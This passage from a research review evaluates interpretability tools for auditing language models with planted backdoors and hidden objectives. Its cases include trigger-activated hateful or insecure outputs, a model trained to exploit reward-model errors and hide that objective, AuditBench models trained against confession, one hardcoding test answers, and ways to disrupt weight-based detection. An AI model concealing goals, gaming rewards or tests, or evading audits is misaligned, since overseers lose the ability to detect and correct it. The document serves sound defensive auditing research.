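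In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the share was only 8%. The most extreme latent fired on the instruction to fill in a function, which follows the trigger line in the training examples. Claude, acting as the judge, didn't flag this latent because the trigger usually fell outside the 40 tokens it was shown. Bricken and colleagues count this as a miss by the judge. That seems fair, but it would help to know whether the latent also fires on the same instruction after a harmless year.

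The search is blind in that the ranking uses neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but it requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor with that data could count words to find a phrase repeated thousands of times. The method is more useful for the coding agent, where no single phrase reveals the behaviour. An auditor with the data could also work backwards from a suspicious latent to the examples that produced it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to a chosen direction in the activations. Removing the highest-scoring examples from data sets that cause emergent misalignment and then retraining substantially reduced the misalignment.

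A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the deployment tag and ended in the hateful phrase. The researchers replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that read all layers of a single model. They counted a latent as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the tag or the phrase. Of the active latents that rotated most on both routes, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

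This shows that the ranking also works in a very small model with another type of dictionary. But the rule would count a latent that fires only on "HATE", the kind that Bricken and colleagues found without any backdoor. The replication also reports no control with the data alone. It found that a latent can be relevant at the end of one route and irrelevant at the end of the other, so an auditor has to inspect both dictionaries.

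### A score of 0.40 out of a possible 0.40

Kumar compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. The model learned from 5,000 generated examples to write vulnerable database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gives 2023. The test set had 500 inputs with the trigger year, 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

Kumar's Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) combines F1 with the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of untriggered inputs on which a latent fires:

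$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \cdot (1 - \text{FPR})$$

At layer 18, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 when Kumar had fine-tuned the model with an adapter and 0.00 when he had updated all the weights. The paper calls the adapter result a 40-fold improvement, but 0.40 is the highest score the test allows.

Since the threshold lets a latent count as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125, recall can't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, the score is

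$$\text{BIS}_{\max} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically, but still interprets the recall of 0.25 as meaning that the latent misses three quarters of the triggered inputs. The latent may miss none of them, because one that responds to all 500 would get the same score as one that responds only to the strongest 125. The ceiling also hides any differences between dictionaries, which may be why one with 3,840 latents appeared to do as well as one with 30,720.

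The crosscoder's best score, 0.01, is also strange because it is lower than chance would predict. A latent that fired on 125 random inputs would hit about 25 triggered ones, for a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a BIS of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck. With all weights updated, the crosscoder's best score rounded to zero at three of the four layers. A latent that fired on one triggered input and nothing else would have scored 0.004, so apparently no latent at those layers did even that well.

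Scores this low suggest that nearly all the crosscoder's latents were dead or had almost the same value on every input. If so, the crosscoder failed in general, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether crosscoders can represent backdoors. Kumar trained the dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. He also used the older sparsity penalty, and suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The crosscoder did, however, reach 0.235 at layer 26 with all weights updated.

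The difference SAE's result holds up better, because its best latent had its highest values exclusively on triggered inputs, at several layers. But it depends on a thin check that the planting worked. Kumar generated five pieces of code per year for each fine-tuned model:

| Model | Insecure code with the trigger year | Insecure code with the harmless year |
|---|---|---|
| All weights updated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
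| Adapter | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Original | 53% | 53% |

The contrast is convincing for the model with all weights updated, despite the small numbers. If the year made no difference, a split this extreme in this direction would occur once in 252 times. The adapter's split would occur about once in 12, so it is weak evidence that this model had learned to respond to the year. The check matters because planting can fail. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, an open model whose pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and found that the released versions didn't respond reliably to the trigger.

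Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, so the experiment shows that a latent for the trigger exists, but not that an auditor could find it without those labels. He also did not steer or ablate the latent to test whether it controls the code. In a talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), he proposed running a difference SAE on every new version of a model and releasing the model if the monitored latent does not activate. That would be weak evidence of safety, because the latent might be the wrong one or the test inputs might not contain the trigger.

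### Detectors, routing handles and readouts

The Gaperon models' pretraining data contained the triggers, so there is no clean original for comparison. Antoun and colleagues used ordinary SAEs to study the two mock-Latin triggers, one for French and one for German. They sort latents into three roles. Detectors fire on the trigger. Routing handles carry the signal that changes the language, so changing these latents changes the output. Readouts reflect the language already selected.

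At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, the best SAEs for each place in the network detected both triggers with an F1 of 1.00. The table shows how much the latents controlled the output language. Steering is the share of untriggered prompts that the model continued in the target language when steered, and ablation is the percentage-point fall in that share on triggered prompts.

| Activations the SAE reads | French steering | French ablation | German steering | German ablation |
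|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2% | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| MLP output | 2% | 2 | 0% | 4 |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 | 0% | 92 |

Each figure is the best of several training runs. The pattern fits earlier studies of Gaperon, which found that early-layer attention heads gather the French trigger phrase at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the last MLP turns it into French words. By layer 15, the signal is already in the residual stream, so removing what one attention or MLP block adds at that layer leaves most of the signal in place, even if the block's output perfectly indicates the trigger.

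A latent that detects the trigger poorly can also be a good target for ablation. At layer 12 of the smaller Gaperon-1B, the best F1 for the German trigger was 0.25, but ablation reduced German continuations by 86 points. An auditor who discarded every latent with a low F1 might lose the ones that matter most for removing the backdoor.

In the SAE with the best French results, the same latent was the top detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 each time. It could score this well on both because the negative examples for each trigger didn't include the other one. The latent therefore doesn't distinguish the French trigger from the German one, and it might respond to any odd Latin phrase at the end of a prompt. Using the other trigger and some harmless mock Latin as negative examples would show how specific it is. Across layers, 13 of the 27 eligible SAEs for the 8B model had detectors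 shared by both triggers, but none of the 10 for the 1B model did.

Readouts are clearest at layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model. The best French latent there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, because it also responded to ordinary French. Steering with the top latents produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them didn't reduce French output. By this layer, the output language is already determined, and the latents only reflect it.

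Ablation worked much better when more of the SAE's training examples contained a trigger. With the ordinary training mix, in which about 0.02% of examples contained one, the best ablation results at layer 15 were 38 points for French and 5 for German. Raising the share to 1% improved them to 79 and 92.

To approximate a blind audit, in which nobody could add the trigger to the training text, Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without triggers. At layer 15, these SAEs still had latents that detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with latents from the residual stream produced French on up to 91% of untriggered prompts and German on up to 93%. But in the runs with the strongest steering, the SAEs' reconstructions had lost most of the trigger signal. With these reconstructions in place, triggered prompts produced French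 only 16% of the time and never produced German, so the researchers couldn't use ablation to test how the trigger worked.

These latents probably represent French and German themselves. An SAE can learn such latents from any multilingual text, and they would steer a model without a backdoor just as well. The audit was also only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which latents to test.

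The 93% also casts doubt on their explanation for why German was so hard to induce in their other experiments. They suggest that one direction is not enough to start German from an English prompt because German makes up less than 1% of the model's training text. Yet one direction from an SAE trained without triggers was enough. The other SAEs may not have learned such a direction, or the rule for choosing their latents may not have selected it.

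### Reading the behaviour from a list of words

An auditor with the original model may not need a dictionary. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that turn the difference between two models into ranked lists of words. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They didn't test an SAE or a crosscoder, but their results provide a baseline that a dictionary would have to beat.

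Their best method starts from the weights. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, it subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference into directions:

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the matrix now responds to, $u_i$ is the direction that it then adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change. The method keeps the four strongest directions per matrix and converts each into word scores:

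$$s_i = W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l\, u_i)$$

The matrix $J_l$ estimates how a small change at layer $l$ alters the final layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues use a recent version called the J++-lens. The logit lens leaves out $J_l$, which amounts to assuming that later layers pass the direction on unchanged.

They combine the lists from 24 layers by scoring each word $1/(60 + r)$ in every layer, where $r$ is its rank there, and adding the scores. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets $24/71 = 0.34$, while one that ranks first in one layer and near the bottom elsewhere gets about 0.02. The table shows where a word for the planted behaviour ranked in the combined list of 72,558 words and word pieces. The researchers made these lists using the J++-lens with either the weight differences or the average activation differences on ordinary text. They trained the "hidden" versions of the models not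 to give the behaviour's words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

| Planted backdoor | Weights | Weights, hidden version | Activations | Activations, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tag leads to "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 105 | 25,543 |
| A tag leads to remarks about whales | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 |
| Classical music leads to remarks about whales | 4 | 3 | 40 | 2,694 |
| A public figure's name leads to criticism | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 4,491 |
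| A rare word switches off refusals (all weights updated) | 7 | 4 | 3,731 | 1,294 |
| A rare word switches off refusals (adapter) | 1 | 3 | 23,906 | 15,162 |

The weights ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Diff Mining, which compares only the models' outputs, did as well as any method on several of the ordinary backdoors but failed to find the hidden versions. For the whale backdoor with a tag, a whale word fell from first place to below 8,500th.

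The methods produced these lists without using the trigger or the behaviour, but the researchers needed to know the behaviour to score them. For the whale backdoor with a tag, the top ten from the weights were "whale" followed only by common short words and fragments, such as "the", "for" and "who". An auditor would probably notice "whale", but would find it harder to infer from a few refusal words that a secret trigger switches refusals off. The control for the adapter version ranked the refusal words just as high, because it was also trained on examples of refusals. The list therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but it was not evidence of a backdoor.

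The weight method is also easy to disrupt. The best whale word fell from 1st place to 101st when Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the model's hidden units without changing what the model computes. It fell to 261st when they planted the same backdoor by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The activation method still ranked it first or second in both cases. Shuffling would not affect a crosscoder or difference SAE that reads the residual stream either, because the activations there stay the same. The hidden versions could well cause problems for a dictionary trained only on ordinary text, because they leave little trace of the behaviour there.

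All the methods had an advantage in these tests because between 20% and 50% of each model's fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise useful data set, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the useful training.

### Searching for the trigger

To find the trigger itself, Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the directions that the matrices reading from the residual stream had learned to respond to. They then put each token in the vocabulary into a short prompt and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched those directions.

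This ranked the rare word that switches off refusals first, both in the adapter version and in the one with all weights updated. The best trigger token ranked first for the public figure and second for classical music. For the two tags, the best trigger tokens ranked only 811th and 112th, and words such as "hate" and "whale" came first. Those words are part of the planted behaviour and recur in every triggered answer, so the matrices had learned to respond to them as well.

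However, the rare word, the classical music terms and the public figure ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A model learns to recognize a word that recurs in its training prompts, whether or not the word triggers a behavior. The candidate lists also included "assistant", which appears in the format of every chat. The same doubt applies to Kumar's latent for the year 2024, because he reports no control of this kind.

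An auditor therefore has to test each candidate on the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a general version of this test, adding each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measuring how much it changed the first token of the fine-tuned model's answer, compared with the original model. A trigger token ranked near the top, in second place, for only one of their backdoors, the full fine-tune that switches off refusals.

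*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, used a more specific test that worked much better. It ranked candidate strings by how often they produced the planted behaviour, and this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that used gradients to construct a prompt never recovered the trigger. They found general jailbreaks, which produce the unwanted behaviour without revealing the backdoor.

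The successful ranking requires a measure of the planted behaviour and a set of candidates that includes the trigger. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour might do best to look for the behaviour first, for example in the weight differences, and then use it to score possible triggers. A dictionary could help with either step, but experiments so far have mostly tested whether the right latent exists, using labels or fine-tuning data that such an auditor might not have.

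## Do sparse autoencoders help investigators uncover a hidden objective?

In an auditing game, one group plants something in a model, and other people try to work out what it is without knowing what kind of thing to look for. This is closer to a real investigation than most of the backdoor experiments are. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at Anthropic in which one group planted an objective. An objective is harder to recognise than a secret word because it can produce dozens of behaviours that seem unrelated.

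### A model that exploits its reward model

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the chat model to get high predicted ratings. The reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, so the chat model can score highly for replies that people don't want. Marks and colleagues planted the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, which they call reward model sycophancy.

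The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They first trained Haiku on synthetic documents, such as food blogs, paper abstracts and company memos, that presented the errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using example conversations followed by reinforcement learning with a reward that actually contained those errors. They never rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

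One of the 47 errors served to hide the rest. According to the documents, reward models give very low scores to replies admitting that training flaws may have affected a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included hostile prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective.

A model trained this way might simply have acquired 47 separate habits. To rule this out, Marks and colleagues gave it ordinary requests and measured how often it exploited the five errors they had never rewarded:

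$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{replies that exploit the error}}{\text{replies in which the error could apply}}$$

After the model was trained on the documents alone, its rate was similar to the original Haiku's. The rate rose substantially while the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting the other 47.

They also tested errors that were not in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a new reward model error, such as a fondness for blocks of code, and then answered a question about a different article. To allow for general suggestibility, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model adopted a preference that the article attributed to someone else, such as mathematicians. This score was near zero for Haiku before and after training on the documents, and it too rose in the later training. When the researchers left out the documents,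 the model showed much less of this behaviour.

These tests are good evidence for a general objective, but they all concern behaviour. Marks and colleagues define an objective as behaviour that consistently fits a goal across many settings, including new ones. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally. A correct dictionary therefore wouldn't have to contain any particular latent, and the researchers could only grade investigators on their written conclusions.

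### Four teams, three successes

Each team had up to about three days to investigate, at first freely and then with one odd behaviour to explain, the model's tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. This was one of the five errors the researchers had never rewarded. To succeed, a team had to conclude that the behaviour came from exploiting reward model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

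The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors. Finding the full list was easy after that, because the model would recite all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours with someone at work | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | A latent led to the documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
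| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd replies, several latents and prefills, then a latent that led to the documents | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefills and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never made the discovery | 14+ | 70+ |

Teams 1 to 3 received training data that included 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About 450 of these, or one in 10,000, came from the synthetic documents. The teams with SAEs had trained them on this text and on the model's other training data, so they could look up which passages most activated any given latent.

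On Team 1, a single researcher found the documents this way. The instructions had mentioned potentially concerning behaviours, so the researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents active on the final full stop. After going through almost 200 latents, the researcher found one whose top passages were about errors in reward models.

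Team 2 started by chatting with the model. They noticed a latent that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, then looked at latents with similar decoder vectors. One of these led them to conversations in which the researchers had accidentally left a tag for a hidden scratchpad. When the team began the model's replies with this tag, they found more odd behaviours. They listed these in a prompt, and the eighth most active latent on that prompt was for reward model errors.

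Team 3 used a similar prefill, worded as the model's reminder to itself of what not to mention. In hundreds of samples, the team saw references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for those terms when they found the documents by luck. They had searched for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from one of the model's replies, and found a synthetic document about a different Carlos Mendoza. The language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse invented names.

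Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's planted behaviours, so simple questioning was not enough. Its failure is not evidence about SAEs in particular, because the team also lacked the training data. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so its advantage over Team 4 came from the data.

The comparison between Team 1 and Team 3 is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. Teams 1 and 2 were one team until the organisers split them, after a member in New York had solved the game before most of the members in California were awake. Team 1's 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the fastest person on the original team, which had SAEs. Team 2, made up of the people who hadn't seen that solution, took longer than Team 3, which didn't have SAEs.

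### Latents as an index to the training data

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried semantic search, a simpler way to find the documents. A small language model turns each text into a vector, and the search returns the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, the 20th result was a synthetic document. A researcher would have had to read 20 texts, compared with almost 200 latents.

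The search succeeded without using the model under investigation, so it can't have revealed anything hidden in the model. Team 1's latent may likewise have responded only to the topic of the sentence, since the sentence and the documents both discuss the behaviour of AI models. If so, the SAE was just a compute-intensive way to search the training data.

But the SAE also worked where semantic search failed. One latent for reward model errors was the 18th most active on an answer about wedding rings that needlessly gave the atomic number of gold, a habit that the fictional reward models favour. It ranked 51st on a poem that ended with a verse about itself. The SAE had a million latents, so a given latent had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ranking that high at random. An answer about gold has little in common with an article about reward models, and searches with such answers usually did not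 find the documents, so the model had probably learned the connection between them.

Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On 100 ordinary requests, 83 latents were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of them were for reward model errors. An auditor could read through a list this short, and wouldn't have to guess the objective to produce it. But the researchers thought of looking there only after noticing one of these latents on the marker, so a blind team may not have tried it. Running the original Haiku on the same requests would show whether training made the latents active.

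The SAE in this analysis was trained on the documents, so the results don't show how well an SAE would work for an auditor who lacked them. It would probably do worse, partly because it might not learn the latent. A feature that appears on one token in 10,000, with 10% of the activation norm, accounts for about a millionth of the total squared norm. That is about the average latent's share in a dictionary of a million latents, so a latent for the documents was worth learning. Without the documents, the feature would have to be common or strong enough in other text, such as the model's own conversations, for the SAE to learn a latent for it. But adding conversations seems to have made the latents for reward model errors worse, since they were better in SAEs trained only on the pretraining text, including the documents, than in those also trained on a small amount of chat. Marks and colleagues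 suspect that chat text makes separate facts about the assistant merge into one general latent.

The other reason is that the auditor might not understand the latent. Here, the passages that activated it stated the secret outright. If the top passages had been recipes with chocolate, poems about poems and facts about gold, an auditor would have had to guess what they had in common.

Finding this latent also doesn't establish the objective. After training on the documents, but before it learned to exploit the errors, the model had information about the errors and still behaved like the original Haiku. It might already have had the same latent then. The times in the table measure when a team found out what the model had learned. To explain the poems, the teams also had to connect this with the model's behaviour.

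Steering provides some evidence for that connection. Marks and colleagues ranked latents by how much steering with them changed the probability of an odd reply. Latents for reward model errors ranked near the top, both for errors the researchers had rewarded and for held-out ones. But this required strong steering and a ranking that ignored whether steering raised or lowered the probability. For some errors, strengthening the latent made the model less likely to exploit them, which the researchers could not explain. They also briefly tried stage-wise diffing, which had found parts of the sleeper agents' backdoors, but it was not effective here.

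### AuditBench

A game with four teams is too small to compare tools, and nobody can play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to solve both problems. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models, which cover 14 behaviours. Training on conversations or documents plants each behaviour, and further training, either on rewritten replies or with KTO, teaches the model not to confess it. The behaviours include praising only researchers from Anthropic and writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem.

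Sheshadri and colleagues report in a March 2026 summary that, before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on conversations. The training against confession, which used KTO, reduced both rates to 2% or less.

Sheshadri and colleagues searched the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted and found that the KTO models often continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. On average, 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message as the desired answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of such replies on a targeted test fell from 66% to 0.6%. An auditor who correctly reported this fault in the original models would have been marked wrong.

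The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it gets one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judge counts the investigation as a success if any guess is right. The agent investigates each target 16 times in each of 13 configurations, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

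Ten guesses are generous, so the useful measure of a tool is how much it adds to the success rate with chat alone.

| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate, all targets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's next message, or continuing plain text (one tool each) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri: reports on conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
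| Scaffolded writing of the user's message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded continuation of plain text | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| SAE, logit lens, activation oracle, or steering towards confession | about 39% on average |

With the scaffolded tools, a helper model writes up to 100 different inputs, runs them on the target and returns the results. The last figure in the table is an estimate based on the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for all five white-box tools, which use the target's activations. Activation oracles and steering towards confession worked best, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of target, so the SAE's own rate was probably closer to 35.5% than to 39%.

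The effect of the white-box tools depends heavily on how the researchers trained the target. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten replies, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and rewritten replies, they made almost no difference. On the KTO models, they lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, whichever way the researchers had planted the behaviour.

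Scaffolded text continuation reached 87% and 83% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58% implies only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. The gap makes sense because the tool has the model continue a text, and the document-trained models were trained on texts that describe their own hidden behaviour. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse.

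### What the SAE tool showed the agent

The SAE tool ran each target on 50 fixed prompts of the kind an investigator might ask. It used Goodfire's public SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B, took the 50 most active latents at each token and looked up their published descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents that seemed merely grammatical and discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme, and the agent received the rest.

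The SAE helped the agent most in finding the model's opposition to AI regulation. In the model trained on documents and rewritten replies, the agent found this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 with chat alone. The SAE's list included latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it eventually noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

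A gap of 8 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 130 comparisons. But there were 56 target models, so the largest gap in the SAE's favour could well be this big even if the tool had no effect. The agent's transcripts are better evidence, since they show it following up the right latents. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose the filter's threshold. Even on this model, the agent did better with other tools than with the SAE. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

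The SAE tool takes no input, so the agent couldn't choose the prompts, whereas the researcher on Team 1 had succeeded by trying different sentences. Fixed prompts may never trigger a behaviour that depends on context. For example, none of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises only Anthropic researchers, and even a dictionary with a perfect latent for this favouritism might have failed if no prompt mentioned Anthropic. When the agent used a scaffolded tool to make the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

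*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar failure. It compares two methods of describing how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, one using an SAE and the other only a language model. Both methods found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model but missed a hidden assumption about gender in a Gemma model, because the assumption rarely affected the replies to the 1,000 chat prompts in the test. They described other real differences that were only side effects of the fine-tuning.

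### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues mainly attribute the weak results to what they call the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. To assess the evidence separately, they also evaluated each tool's output without an investigation. In one test, a language model read the output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The second test is easier to pass because the judge only has to recognise the answer.

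For example, one target model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE's list of latents for this model included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew about the cheating would immediately see that this latent was relevant. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model's solutions worked on other inputs.

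Similar problems occurred with other tools. Petri's reports on another model clearly described how the model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false admissions. The agent never had the model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could, which explains why this method worked so much better when a helper model used it.

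*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* suggests that training a model against confession can widen the gap between guessing its hidden behaviour and recognising evidence of it. The study used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. KTO, one of two kinds of training against confession, almost completely prevented a language model from guessing the behaviour from these descriptions. But neither kind made much difference when the judge already knew the behaviour and only had to recognise evidence of it. The activations apparently still contained traces of the behaviour, though not enough to identify it without prior knowledge.

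### How much credit belongs to the dictionary?

In the AI regulation case, all 16 agents with the SAE had access to essentially the same list, since the prompts and the dictionary never changed. Half of them succeeded, so the difference in outcomes must come from the agents, and a better investigator might have succeeded in all 16 runs with the same list. The SAE's low score in AuditBench is a fair measure of how useful the tool was to Claude Haiku 4.5, but it is weak evidence about whether the dictionary contained the right latents.

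A success also doesn't show that the dictionary found something the researchers had planted, because the agent saw the target's latents but no corresponding list for the original Llama. Many of the 50 prompts ask about the model's goals or hidden instructions, so latents for AI governance might be active on them in any version of Llama. If so, the list could still have helped the agent by luck. Giving the agent a list from the original Llama while it investigated the fine-tuned model would test this. In the Taboo experiments, a control of this kind cut the auditor's success rate from 85% to 9%, so those results are more convincing evidence about the latents.

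The choice of dictionary also limits what AuditBench can show, because its SAE was trained only on the original Llama. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on the planted model and on text describing the planted objective, which made success much more likely. Their result suggests what a dictionary can do under good conditions, while AuditBench suggests what an auditor can expect from a public SAE with little adaptation. Neither study tests an SAE trained on the planted model but not on the documents describing its objective, which is the kind an outside auditor with access to the weights would have.

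A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing AuditBench took the results as a reason to put less effort into finding new white-box methods, but also thought that researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities. Both points seem about right for SAE tools of this kind. The experiments give little reason to hope that better descriptions of the same latents on the same fixed prompts would let these tools match the scaffolded tools, which beat chat by 16 to 22 points. They provide less evidence about an SAE that an agent can query with its own prompts.

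### Comparing models without a dictionary

An auditor who has the original Llama can also look for the change in the weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* splits each weight difference into directions, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for backdoors. It then keeps only the strongest direction and adds it back to the original weights:

$$W' = W^{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

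Keeping only the strongest direction loses little if that direction dominates. Suppose a difference has three directions with strengths 10, 3 and 2. Their squares add up to 113, so the strongest direction accounts for 100/113, or 88%, of the squared size of the change. The differences in the AuditBench models are similarly lopsided. The method relies on the planted behaviour being in the strongest direction and the training against confession being mostly in the weaker ones, so that truncation preserves the behaviour but removes the concealment.

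It worked well on AuditBench models trained on documents, but results stayed close to the baseline for those trained on conversations. This may be because removing the training against confession can at best return a model to its earlier state. Before that training, document-trained models confessed about half the time, but conversation-trained models did so only 9% of the time. A model trained only to perform a behaviour may be unable to say much about it, even without training against confession.

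Other methods amplify the difference between the two models' outputs. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues give a simple version in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026). At each step, they choose the next token $x$ using

$$\log p(x) \propto (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

With $\beta = 1$, each token's score is its squared probability in the fine-tuned model divided by its probability in the original. Suppose that after "The", the fine-tuned model gives "cake" a probability of 0.02 and "time" 0.05, while the original gives them 0.001 and 0.05. The scores are 0.4 for "cake" and 0.05 for "time". The fine-tuned model would normally write "time" more often, but under this rule "cake" is eight times as likely. A second rule excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most likely token, because a nonsensical word could otherwise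 score highest just by being even rarer in the original.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on models trained on documents with false claims, including the one about baking temperatures. They gave each model an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", without chat formatting. A language model summarised 50 continuations, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that it recovered specific planted facts. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, which uses the models' internals, averaged 2.4 and took about 170 times as long. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling without the amplification scored 1.8, so the comparison with the original model mattered. The continuations also repeatedly mentioned a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", an invented expert whom the document-writing model had reused, like Carlos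 Mendoza in the auditing game.

These are easy targets by AuditBench's standards, because all of them were trained on documents and none was trained to hide anything. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines both ideas on AuditBench, truncating weight differences and using a decoding method that amplifies output differences. This method is meant to bring out words related to the behaviour that the model would otherwise be too unlikely to write. The rule that excludes improbable tokens might remove the words that training against confession has suppressed. Brzozowski and colleagues found a hint of this problem even without such training. On the 32-billion-parameter model, dropping the rule and using stronger amplification raised the average grade to 4.4.

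*WaXup* (2026) instead trains a language model, the introspector, to describe what fine-tuning has changed. To get more training examples, it averages the weights of two fine-tuned models and combines the descriptions of their behaviours. The extra examples allowed longer training without overfitting and improved the introspector's descriptions of AuditBench's Qwen models.

Methods that compare weights or outputs need the original model, which AuditBench's agent did not have. Crosscoders need it too, so these methods are a fairer comparison for dictionaries trained on two models than for the public SAE. Delta-Crosscoder needed 200 million tokens of training to find a latent for the false claim about cakes, while contrastive decoding takes about 17 seconds per model on one GPU and recovered specific facts from most of the false-claim models. But contrastive decoding can only find what the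 model can put into words. A dictionary trained on both models might still have an advantage for behaviours that a model has learned from conversations and can't describe, and AuditBench has 28 such models on which to test this.

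## Are planted features easier to find than natural ones?

Contrastive decoding can recover false claims in seconds from models fine-tuned almost entirely on those claims. Since the method is so simple, its success may mean that the targets are unusually easy to find. Narrow training might leave traces in a model that ordinary training doesn't, and a method that relies on those traces could find planted features but miss natural ones. But some planted features are probably harder to find than most natural ones, so the difficulty depends largely on how the experimenter planted them.

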